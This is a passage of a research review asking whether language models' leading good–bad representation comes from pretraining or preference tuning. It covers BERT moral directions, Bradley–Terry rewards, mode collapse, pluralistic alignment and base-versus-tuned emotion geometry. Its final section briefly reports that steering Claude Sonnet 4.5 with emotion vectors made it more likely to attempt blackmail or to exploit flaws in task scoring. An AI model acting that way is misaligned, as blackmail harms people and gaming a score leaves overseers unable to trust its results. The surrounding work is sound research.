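These findings would support the pretraining view directly if they came from base models, but most of them probably don't. Kozlowski and colleagues say that their Gemma 3 models were instruction-tuned, but not whether the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in their replications were base or tuned. Kozlowski and Boutyline don't specify this for their models either, but they wrote their prompts as exchanges between a user and an assistant, a format that suits tuned models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the base version of one of the same models, produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format.

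Kozlowski and Boutyline almost certainly used the post-trained version of Qwen3 32B in a replication, because the base version that appears in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is unavailable to outside researchers.

The embedding table can still be good evidence about pretraining if tuning barely alters it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compared the output matrices of base and instruction-tuned models, which turn the final activations into scores for each possible next token. The main directions of the matrix largely persisted through tuning. The paper explains this by citing a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, since such a small, scattered change is unlikely to rotate the main directions of a large matrix by much. This supports Kozlowski and colleagues' result only indirectly, because they studied the input embedding table.

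Hidden layers are less reliable for this purpose. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separates reasoning tasks from factual recall. After reinforcement learning, the model's activations still separated the two kinds of task perfectly, but the new direction had an average cosine of only .45 with the old one (an angle of about 63 degrees). Tuning can therefore change the direction that encodes information without removing the information. For emotions, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found little change between base and tuned versions in five model families, but a large change in Gemma 3 1B, one of the models that Kozlowski and colleagues used.

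Networks trained only on text are better evidence. Kozlowski and colleagues point to earlier work that found good–bad directions in networks like word2vec, which learns word vectors from which words appear near each other. *Semantic projection* (2018) tested how well such vectors reproduce human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The median correlation was .47, and the range was from .94 for the gender of names to −.15 for the cost of cities. None of these vectors involved preference tuning, and neither did the base OLMo models in which Reblitz-Richardson saw a shared moral component form within a few thousand training steps.

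Text alone is therefore enough to produce a good–bad direction. It's harder to show that text alone makes this direction the largest component of a model's evaluations. Two older studies appear to show this, because they found a leading component for morality or wellbeing in models without preference tuning.

### The moral direction in BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) took 54 verbs and short phrases for actions, put each into ten questions such as "Should I lie?" and averaged BERT's ten sentence vectors for each action. They ran a principal component analysis on the 54 averages. The first component explained 25.64% of the variance and ranged from "kill" and "murder" to "congratulate"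 and "welcome".

The researchers compared positions along this component with people's yes-or-no answers to 117 moral questions. The correlation was .78 for 29 participants in Darmstadt and .79 for 234 online participants from ten countries. Positions along the component also depended somewhat on context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4.

This leading component, PC1, depended on the choice of verbs and on the model. Schramowski and colleagues had taken most of their verbs from lists that an earlier method had scored as very positive or very negative, then added neutral ones. With random verbs, PC1 explained only 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with people's answers ranged from none to moderate. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, another network for representing sentences, the first two components explained 12.11% and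 7.86%, and the researchers found no clear single moral direction.

A more serious problem for the pretraining view is that the researchers got the sentence vectors from Sentence-BERT, not from BERT alone. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), a forerunner of the study, describes Sentence-BERT as a modification of pretrained BERT that makes sentences easier to compare. Sentence-BERT's developers trained BERT further on pairs of sentences labeled by how the two relate, such as whether one contradicts the other.

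*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the earlier study, repeated the analysis with and without this extra training. The table gives the correlation between the models' moral scores and people's answers. XLM-R is a multilingual model, and the other rows use a separate model for each language.

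| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, pretraining only | −.13 | .46 | .07 | .10 | .70 |
| Separate models, after sentence-pair training | .86 | .76 | .81 | .84 | .80 |
| XLM-R, pretraining only | −.30 | −.07 | −.03 | −.14 | .10 |
| XLM-R, after sentence-pair training | .86 | .77 | .74 | .81 | .86 |

Pretraining alone sometimes made morality the leading component. The Chinese model reached .70, and a multilingual version of BERT reached .65 in English and .62 in Chinese. Most of the other results were close to zero, and sentence-pair training raised all of them to at least .74.

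This could be because the sentence-pair training taught the models the moral distinction. Alternatively, they may have learned it in pretraining, but PC1 didn't capture it because differences in wording or topic accounted for more of the variance. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because it ranks directions by how much variance they carry. A probe can find a direction that carries little variance, and Reblitz-Richardson's probes succeeded in a base OLMo model with the same kind of sentence averages as the pretraining-only rows of the table. This favours the second explanation, although OLMo is newer and larger than the models in the table.

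Hämmerl and colleagues' result also complicates the case for preference tuning. The sentence-pair labels describe logical relations, not choices between better and worse answers, yet training on them moved a good–bad distinction to PC1. If PC1 becomes more evaluative after a chat model is tuned, the cause may be supervised training of some kind rather than preference comparisons specifically.

### Wellbeing in text embeddings

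*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) makes the stronger claim that language models learn implicit representations of human utility "purely from self-supervised learning", meaning from text without human labels. The study used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, the bristles of a new toothbrush either feel soft or hurt the speaker's gums.

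The researchers ran a principal component analysis on the scenarios' embeddings and kept only the first component, PC1. They then used the human labels to decide which end of the component was the pleasant one and where to put the threshold. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported in a fuller account, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, that PC1 of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A large BERT model that other researchers had trained on the labelled dataset scored 74.6%.

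The embeddings held more information about wellbeing than one component captured. The best accuracy rose to 81.84% with 300 components, and 10 to 50 were often enough to match the best existing results. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of scenarios also helped PC1, because the dataset was designed to isolate differences in pleasantness.

The training of these models again weakens the inference. Text-embedding-ada-002 is an embedding model, built to give related texts similar vectors. Freire and colleagues cite OpenAI's method for such models, contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Contrastive training can work without human labels, so "self-supervised" may still be accurate, but it goes beyond predicting the next word. Three of the four model families in the study were of this kind. The exception was DeBERTa,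 which Microsoft pretrained on text. The researchers suspected that with only a few components, DeBERTa did little better than guessing.

In both studies, a good–bad distinction reliably becomes the leading component in models trained to compare whole texts, but only sometimes in models with pretraining alone. Preference tuning therefore isn't necessary for it, but the studies don't show that predicting text is sufficient.

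### Whether the model uses the direction

A direction that researchers can read from a model's activations may have little influence on what the model does. For example, Schramowski and colleagues had BERT complete sentences of the form "[action] is a ___ behaviour". The moral direction gave "harming animals" the lowest possible score, −1.0, but BERT's most likely completions, after the researchers excluded "common", were "social", "natural" and "human".

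They also used the moral direction to make another model, GPT-2, less toxic. At each step, a filter scored GPT-2's possible next words by BERT's moral direction and removed those that made the text's score too negative. For prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. Because the researchers applied the direction from outside, this doesn't show that either model had been using it to evaluate its own text.

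Hämmerl and colleagues found that the direction often responded to single words. The English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the phrase "like you". XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) as positive, perhaps because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The models also had trouble with negation. When the researchers scored a standard questionnaire on moral foundations, the relative importance of the foundations did not match the average pattern in any human sample. So a direction can correlate .86 with people's ratings of short phrases without being a good measure of moral judgment.

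Steering gives better evidence that a model uses the direction. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word along one axis, the model's answers about that word changed. Lu and colleagues changed a model's opinions by steering along their axis. Both results probably come from tuned models, so they don't establish that base models use the direction in the same way.

### From word meanings to values

Even if pretraining fully explains the three dimensions of word associations, values could have many more. Osgood claimed only that the three dimensions were "a universal framework underlying certain affective or connotative aspects of language" (quoted in *Social Robot Modelling of Human Affective State*, 2017), and connotation is only part of what words mean. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) imagine a woman who says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then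 explains that Fred is her dog. The listener understands her by knowing that dogs need feeding and letting out, not by knowing that "dog" is a fairly good, fairly active word.

Averaging also removes much of the difference between people's values. In Kozlowski and colleagues' survey, about 24 people rated each word on each scale, and the analysis used only the mean. If half of them admired a word and half disliked it, the mean would look the same as if everyone had been indifferent. The researchers left out some scales, including liberal–conservative, because people's ratings varied too much for reliable averages. The exclusion makes sense in a study of shared associations, but it removes one of the scales on which people's values differ most.

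Many value conflicts are between things that everyone considers good. Two people may rate "freedom" and "equality" as equally positive but disagree about which should give way when they conflict. The words could have nearly identical positions on all three dimensions, and the analysis would not show their disagreement.

The size of the first component also depends on which scales are used. In the earlier example, 12 of the 28 scales were evaluative, and PC1 explained 23% of the variance. If only six were evaluative, with the same correlations among them, PC1 would explain 12.5%. Kozlowski and colleagues' scales include good–bad, kind–cruel, foolish–wise and sick–healthy, so a large evaluative component partly reflects the choice of scales.

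### The bottleneck argument

One argument for expecting few dimensions, from an online discussion of AI alignment, is that evolution gave humans a limited set of innate drives and that everything people want derives from them. Human values would then have few dimensions to begin with, and any model trained on human writing would learn the same structure.

The argument's author welcomes this conclusion because simple values would be easier to infer from behaviour. Under a standard formula, the number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of dimensions. The author estimates, with little confidence in the exact numbers, that values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations and that values with very few dimensions would take about 200 times fewer.

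Commenters objected that simple drives can produce complicated values, because a person's values also depend on a lifetime of experience. The brain's reward signals may be simple, but that doesn't usefully limit how complex the things it learns from them can be.

The other objection applies directly to language models. A single direction for goodness records how good the model rates something, but the knowledge needed for that rating is elsewhere in the network. A model may also have a single direction for elephants, but one number couldn't explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. Similarly, PC1 can account for a large share of the variance in a model's evaluations even if working out where each case belongs on it takes a great deal of information.

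One participant replied that the knowledge behind the direction must still be limited, since it fits into a model of a few gigabytes along with everything else the model knows. They also expected fewer than ten components to account for most of the variation in how people rank actions. That is an estimate of how many independent ways evaluations vary, so it could be correct even if each component is complicated to compute.

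The bottleneck argument can be tested on people. If their values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. This result would support the premise about human values, but it would not show that models inherit that structure, because a model has no evolved drives and could only acquire the structure through text or tuning.

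## The case that preference tuning compresses values

Tuning is the other possible source of an evaluative core, particularly preference tuning, because it gives each answer one number. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard methods as compressing people's preferences into a single score that supposedly holds for everyone. Developers who use these methods treat conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared standard, even when annotators have different values. The score then determines how much honesty to give up for tact, without anyone having openly chosen that tradeoff.

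*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls the assumption behind this compression "Value Monism" and its effect a "Tyranny of the Majority", in which the preferences of dominant groups suppress those of minorities. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) attributes part of the compression to the comparison data. These data show which of two answers an annotator picked, but not why, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were judging for themselves or for the public good.

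These critics mostly address whose views a model expresses. They don't show that a tuned model represents fewer values internally, so their argument alone can't explain an evaluative core.

### From choices to a score

The rule given earlier for turning a reward gap into a probability of choice is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is simplest in terms of odds:

P(A over B) / P(B over A) = exp(r(A) − r(B)).

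*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must suggest either coffee or tea. If annotators choose coffee 55% of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The gap is the same whether 55% of people always want coffee and the rest always want tea, or everyone is nearly indifferent and picks coffee 55% of the time.

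With more than two answers, the scores also amount to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores in the ideal case where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. At the training optimum, the average win rate that the rewards predict for each answer must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, the rewards and the Borda scores give the same ranking.

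Suppose annotators compare three answers about phones in schools: ban them, limit them to breaks, or allow them. Of the annotators, 52% rank the answers in that order. The other 48% rank limiting first, allowing second and the ban last. The ban wins 52% of its comparisons with each alternative. Limiting wins 48% against the ban and 100% against allowing, an average of 74%, so it gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers the ban. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones in this way, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness.

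Many developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. The ban comes first under that rule, so a single reward doesn't always side with the majority. Under either rule, though, the scores that the language model trains on don't include information about who disagreed with whom.

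### From a score to fewer answers

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores, subject to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Papers write the strength of this penalty in two ways. In the objective described earlier, β multiplies the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues divide the penalty by β, so a large β means weak regularisation. From here on, β has their meaning. The best possible model under this objective is

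π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Despite its name, π_base is whichever model preference tuning starts from, and developers have usually instruction-tuned it already. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this kind of training as updating a prior belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

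The formula multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(β × reward gap). Suppose the starting model expresses two stances equally often, and the reward gap between them is 0.2. At β = 10 the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the tuned model takes the higher-reward stance 88% of the time. At β = 20 the odds become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and it takes that stance 98% of the time.

Bradley–Terry training also assigns a gap of 0.2 to a 55–45 split among annotators. The next table shows the optimum for other majorities when the starting model is evenly balanced.

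| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 10 | At β = 20 | At β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the annotators' proportions. Any larger value exaggerates them, which is how a single reward amplifies majority preferences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make the same point in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* about annotations pooled from many users, where a slight majority in the data can become a strong preference in the model. Xiao and colleagues note that without any penalty, a 51–49 split would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time.

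*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward itself. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the rest, every other answer lowers the average. The KL penalty opposes this pressure toward a single answer but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

### Collapse by design

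*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) finds that, under common settings, even a model that optimised its training objective perfectly would often concentrate on one kind of answer. More computing power, better data or a better optimiser therefore wouldn't fix the lack of variety.

They identified two common ways in which this happens. The first is through a small difference in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a commonly used penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000) makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that the better answer is preferred only about 52.5% of the time. The second is through equal rewards, as in mathematics, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Equal rewards cancel out of the odds, so a correct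 answer that started out much less likely than another stays less likely by the same ratio, whatever the value of β.

When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which is more likely after tuning. If the starting model takes stance B nine times as often as stance A, and A's reward is 0.2 higher, the two become equally likely at β = ln(9)/0.2, or about 11. A becomes more likely than B only above that value, even though annotators prefer A.

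GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This is more extreme than the theory predicts, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2. The theory therefore can't explain the runs that settled on 2. Chance early in training probably contributed, since an answer that the model stops producing can no longer earn a reward.

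A more realistic experiment showed much less collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, and measured how many distinct kinds of answer the trained model gave. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, and these differences are within the margin of error. Training moves a model toward the optimum, but a real run may stop well before reaching it.

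The starting model can also cause the imbalance. Xiao and colleagues considered an "oracle" reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. With this reward model and β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the annotators' odds multiplied by the starting model's. If the starting model favours A by 99 to 1 and 80% of annotators prefer B, the tuned model still chooses A 96% of the time. They call the extreme form of this imbalance "preference collapse", because the annotators on the losing side have almost no effect on the model's choices. In this example, the imbalance comes from earlier training, and preference tuning only fails to correct it.

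Their evidence that starting models are this lopsided is harder to interpret. They generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. A long answer and a short one can take the same stance but differ enormously in probability, so these ratios are weak evidence of how often a model expresses each opinion.

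### A taste for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* adds a cause that lies in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour a conventional answer over an unusual one of equal quality. The paper models this by splitting the reward into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_base(y|x).

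The language model's own probabilities measure typicality here, because the model has learned to predict typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power γ = 1 + αβ. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and the distribution becomes sharper. Among equally useful answers, those that were already common become even more common. This would explain why a model keeps telling the same joke about coffee when many others are just as good.

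To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Answers that were more typical, meaning more probable under a base model, tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. When the difference in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% to 47%.

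This is good evidence that typicality and approval are correlated, but weaker evidence for the size of the sharpening. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. At β = 10, γ would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Answers matched on correctness also still differ in other ways, such as clarity, which could make an answer both more probable and more helpful. The ratings are also of general helpfulness, so they aren't evidence that annotators favour typical moral or political views.

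Part of this preference predates tuning. The same researchers gave five base models 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and checked which answer in each pair the model assigned a higher probability. That answer matched the preference label between about 52% and 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The labels in one dataset came from GPT-4, so human taste isn't the only possible explanation for the agreement. Still, preference tuning seems partly to amplify a ranking that pretraining had already produced.

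### What the formula leaves out

These results concern how often a model gives each answer, and they predict less varied answers and a more fixed default stance. The formula contains no activations, so it doesn't predict how many dimensions the model's representations have. Even the answers can become more concentrated without varying along fewer dimensions.

Suppose a model takes each side of three unrelated issues half the time, independently. Its answers have a participation ratio of 3. If preference tuning moves every issue to 88–12, the total variance falls by 58%, but the ratio is still 3 because the remaining variance is spread equally. The ratio does fall if the reward gaps are uneven. With two issues at 98–2 and the third still at 50–50, it is about 1.3. But the dominant dimension is then the issue on which annotators are evenly divided, which may have nothing to do with good and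 bad.

The claim that preference tuning places every answer on one scale is also only partly true, because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. If a developer added 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, the predicted choices and the optimum would stay the same, because the constant cancels out. These comparisons therefore can't show whether a good apology is better than a good recipe.

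A single score can also reflect several considerations, and a language model may have to distinguish between them to score well. If annotators reward both honesty and kindness, the model needs some way to tell honest answers from dishonest ones and kind answers from unkind ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum also gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, and presents this as protection against collapse. That overstates the practical protection, since an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear. But answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to one another, so the ideal tuned model preserves every distinction among them that affected those odds.

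Changing the prompt can also recover some of the missing variety. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked tuned models for several answers with their probabilities, the models regained 66.8% of the base model's diversity in a creative writing test. The tuned models could still produce many of the alternatives, but they rarely offered them when asked for a single answer.

Instruction tuning can also concentrate a model's answers. Dierking and colleagues point out that when each prompt has one target answer, the optimum gives that answer a probability of 1, without any reward or comparison. If the examples contained different answers to the same prompt, the optimum would reproduce their proportions, so the variety of the training data matters as well as the method.

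To explain an evaluative core, the preference-tuning view must therefore also assume that pressure on a model's answers reduces the number of dimensions in its representations or judgments. The network may lose distinctions that no longer affect what it writes. A strong KL penalty works against this, because losing such a distinction could change the odds between equally rewarded answers. This protection is weak at a large β, and the penalty never applies directly to prompts outside the training set. In relevant experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value, and the models became worse at recognising the opposing side.

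Another possibility is the mixed account, in which preference tuning enlarges a good–bad direction that pretraining produced. Every update is meant to raise the same kind of score, and the easiest way to raise it on many prompts at once might be to rely more on a single signal for answers that people approve of. This is consistent with the formula but does not follow from it.

### Several rewards or a prescribed spread

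Those who think a single reward is the problem have proposed replacing it or limiting its effect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their shared aim as treating disagreement as part of what a model should learn, instead of averaging it away.

One approach is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reviews methods that fit one to each segment of the population. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, learns a reward for each group and optimises for the worst-off group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found that it performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses traits that the groups' preferences share.

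*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) instead proposes that a model's behaviour should reflect the size of each group. Having several rewards doesn't settle how to combine them, and the choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose 55% of people want stance A, 45% want stance B, and each group benefits equally when it gets its way. Without a KL penalty, maximising the benefit of the worse-off group leads to a 50–50 split, while proportionality leads to 55–45.

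Xiao and colleagues keep the single reward and change the penalty. Their method, preference matching, replaces most of the KL penalty with a term that favours varied answers, so that the optimal model reproduces the reward model's choice probabilities. The method reduced a measure of mismatch with those probabilities from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B, where average answer length also rose from 108 to 254 tokens. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold end up equally likely. With this change, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many runs of the experiment with 1 and 2.

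Other researchers propose dropping the scalar reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains the model directly on the probabilities that people prefer one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* compares methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit to users and the average benefit the trained model provides. RLHF and DPO have at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning even without a KL penalty, and with one their distortion can be unlimited.

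In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) presents Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on more than 40 datasets where they have to infer from context what range of answers to produce. He reports that it improves instruction-following, makes models easier to steer, and keeps them from collapsing onto a few answers. If so, post-training doesn't have to narrow a model's output.

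Dierking and colleagues let the developer set how often each perspective should appear, and maximise the usual objective while keeping the model close to that target. Their analysis shows that this changes only the balance between perspectives, and that answers within each perspective keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them. If RLHF alone would produce a 98–2 split and the target is 50–50, giving the target and the original objective equal influence produces 88–12.

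In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 8B model, a practical version of the method improved the balance on one value dimension while rewarding one side of another dimension. This version pools the perspectives across all relevant prompts, because measuring them separately for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by always taking one side on half of the prompts and the other side on the rest, without its answers to any single prompt becoming more varied.

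## What changes between matched base and tuned models

If tuning creates a good–bad axis, or turns a minor one into the leading component, a base model and its tuned version should represent the same text differently. Hollowell ran the most thorough test of this, using emotions. The study compares the base version of Gemma 2 with Google's tuned version at three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters).

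### Six models and one set of stories

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total. Each story had to convey its emotion without naming it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* used the same stories, and one reader checked 300 of them for that paper. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the right emotion, and none named it.

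All six models received the stories as plain text with no chat formatting, so differences in the prompts can't explain differences between versions. Hollowell took the emotion vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through each network.

Before collecting the data, Hollowell also preregistered the main measures, the predicted direction of each change and, for most measures, a floor, the smallest change that would count as an effect. One prediction was that, across 45 of the emotions, tuning would strengthen the correlations between PC1 and human ratings of valence and between PC2 and human ratings of arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is).

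| Gemma 2 model | PC1 share | Participation ratio | PC1 and valence ratings | PC2 and arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 6.90 | .711 | .499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 6.88 | .764 | .363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 7.34 | .715 | .577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 7.61 | .777 | .554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 8.39 | .720 | .668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 8.27 | .772 | .578 |

PC1 follows valence in all three base models, so tuning did not create this axis. Tuning also did not consistently increase PC1's share of the variance, which rose by 0.3 percentage points in the smallest model, fell by 0.7 in the middle one and rose by 0.5 in the largest. The participation ratio also changed little. Model size affected both measures much more than tuning did.

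The emotions also kept almost the same arrangement. Hollowell calculated the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors in each model, then compared these tables of cosines across models. Every base model's table agreed with its tuned version's at above .99, where 1 means identical. The differences were still larger than sampling error, since two resamplings of the same model's stories usually agreed at .9976 or more. Tuning changed the arrangement about as much as a change of model size did, although Hollowell had predicted that tuning would change it less.

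The results for emotions contradict the strong form of the preference-tuning view, under which PC1 should be larger and the participation ratio lower after tuning. The 27B pair is the cleanest case because Google trained its base model from scratch, whereas the two smaller base models were trained partly to imitate a larger model.

The study covers only one model family, but Hollowell cites related findings from others. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a direction for pain from 25 models, including Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and tuned models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck found that tuning largely preserved the order of emotions along the main components in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2.

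### What a change below the floor means

None of the changes in the table reached its floor. This doesn't prove that tuning changed nothing, for reasons that differ between the correlations and the variance shares.

For correlations the floor was .15, which comes from the number of rated emotions. Fisher's transformation converts a correlation into a number z, whose standard error depends only on the sample size n: it is 1/√(n − 3). For the difference between two independent correlations, each based on 45 emotions, the standard error is

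√(1/42 + 1/42) = .22.

A difference of .22 in z corresponds to a difference of about .14 in correlation when the correlation is near .6. Hollowell rounded this up to .15.

The two correlations in each comparison are not independent, however, because both use the same 45 emotions. If this set of emotions happens to produce a high correlation in the base model, it will probably do so in the tuned model too, so subtracting one correlation from the other cancels much of the error. Hollowell estimates that ignoring this makes the floor six to fifteen times stricter.

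The valence correlation rose by .054, .062 and .052 in the three model sizes. The average rise of .056 was not significant in the registered test (p = .32). A later, unregistered analysis that took the shared emotions into account gave an interval that excluded zero, but Hollowell still counts the result as null. In the 27B model, PC1 accounts for 52% of the variation in people's valence ratings before tuning and 60% after. Tuning may therefore make PC1 a slightly better measure of good and bad without making it any larger.

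The same analysis suggests that the fall in the arousal correlation is real for these 45 emotions, contrary to the prediction. But that correlation is sensitive to small choices, such as which layer is measured. In the 2B base model it was .499 at layer 17 and .656 at layer 18, a larger difference than tuning made in any of the three pairs.

The floor of one percentage point for variance shares is more arbitrary. It comes from an earlier study of Claude that gave two figures for the same share, one in a caption and one in a graph, which differed by a point. PC2's share fell after tuning at every model size, by 0.32 points on average. The drop was highly statistically significant, but it counts as null because it is below the floor.

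Resampling the stories typically changed PC1's share by only about 0.1 points, so growth of several points would have been easy to detect. The small changes that the study did detect went in different directions. This is good evidence that Google's tuning, taken as a whole, did not greatly concentrate the variance in these emotion vectors. The study used only the finished models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning and preference tuning had opposite effects that cancelled out.

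### Valence before the first layer

Part of the valence signal is present before the network does any processing. Hollowell repeated the analysis with the embedding table, whose vectors don't depend on context, averaging the vectors for each story's tokens from the 50th onward. The result therefore depended on the story's words but not on their order.

After Hollowell removed three directions that dominate neutral dialogue, PC1 of these vectors at the embedding table correlated .48 to .51 with human valence ratings in all six models. The network's layers raised the correlation to between .71 and .78. For arousal, the correlations at the embedding table were .12 to .18, too weak to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the arousal signal therefore develops as the network processes the words in context.

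The valence correlation depends on the cleaning step. Without it, the correlation was between .03 and .07 in the four smaller models and about .38 in the two largest. The removed directions probably carry information about word frequency, text length and formatting, though Hollowell didn't check this. As in the older studies of sentence embeddings, a good–bad distinction can be present without being the largest source of variance.

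A base model's embedding table comes from pretraining, so this result supports the view that text alone teaches a model to separate good from bad. It also means that PC1 partly reflects the vocabulary of the stories. Hollowell also used word counts, with no language model, to match emotions across two halves of the corpus that shared no topics. The closest match was the correct emotion about 88% of the time. Claude evidently chose different words for different emotions, even without naming them, and any model that encodes word choice will pick up some of that structure. Hollowell did not test whether the valence axis in the later layers is carried forward from the embedding table or is a new direction.

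In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories about the same 171 emotions, then tested both models on both sets. PC1 correlated with valence at between .72 and .83 at the best layer in all four combinations. PC2's correlation with arousal reached .45 and .41 on Gemma's stories, but no more than .21 on Apertus's. Which model wrote the stories thus seems to have little effect on the valence correlation but a large effect on the arousal correlation.

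Valence's correlation with PC1 also depended on the layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked at layer 16 on Gemma's stories. On the Apertus stories, it fell close to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. The model still represented valence, but no longer along PC1. A comparison of base and tuned models at a single layer could mistake such a shift for a change in what the model represents. Van der Ben and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't say whether tuning caused the shift.

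### What tuning moved

Hollowell took the method from Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. PC1 correlated with valence at .81, and PC2 with arousal at .66. Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail or to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. Hollowell did no steering, so it remains unknown whether the emotion vectors in the Gemma models also affect behavior.

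Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude before and after post-training by measuring how strongly each version's activations matched the same set of emotion vectors. Post-training changed these matches more in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. The comparison measures which emotions are active, so it could show a large change even if the number of dimensions stayed the same.

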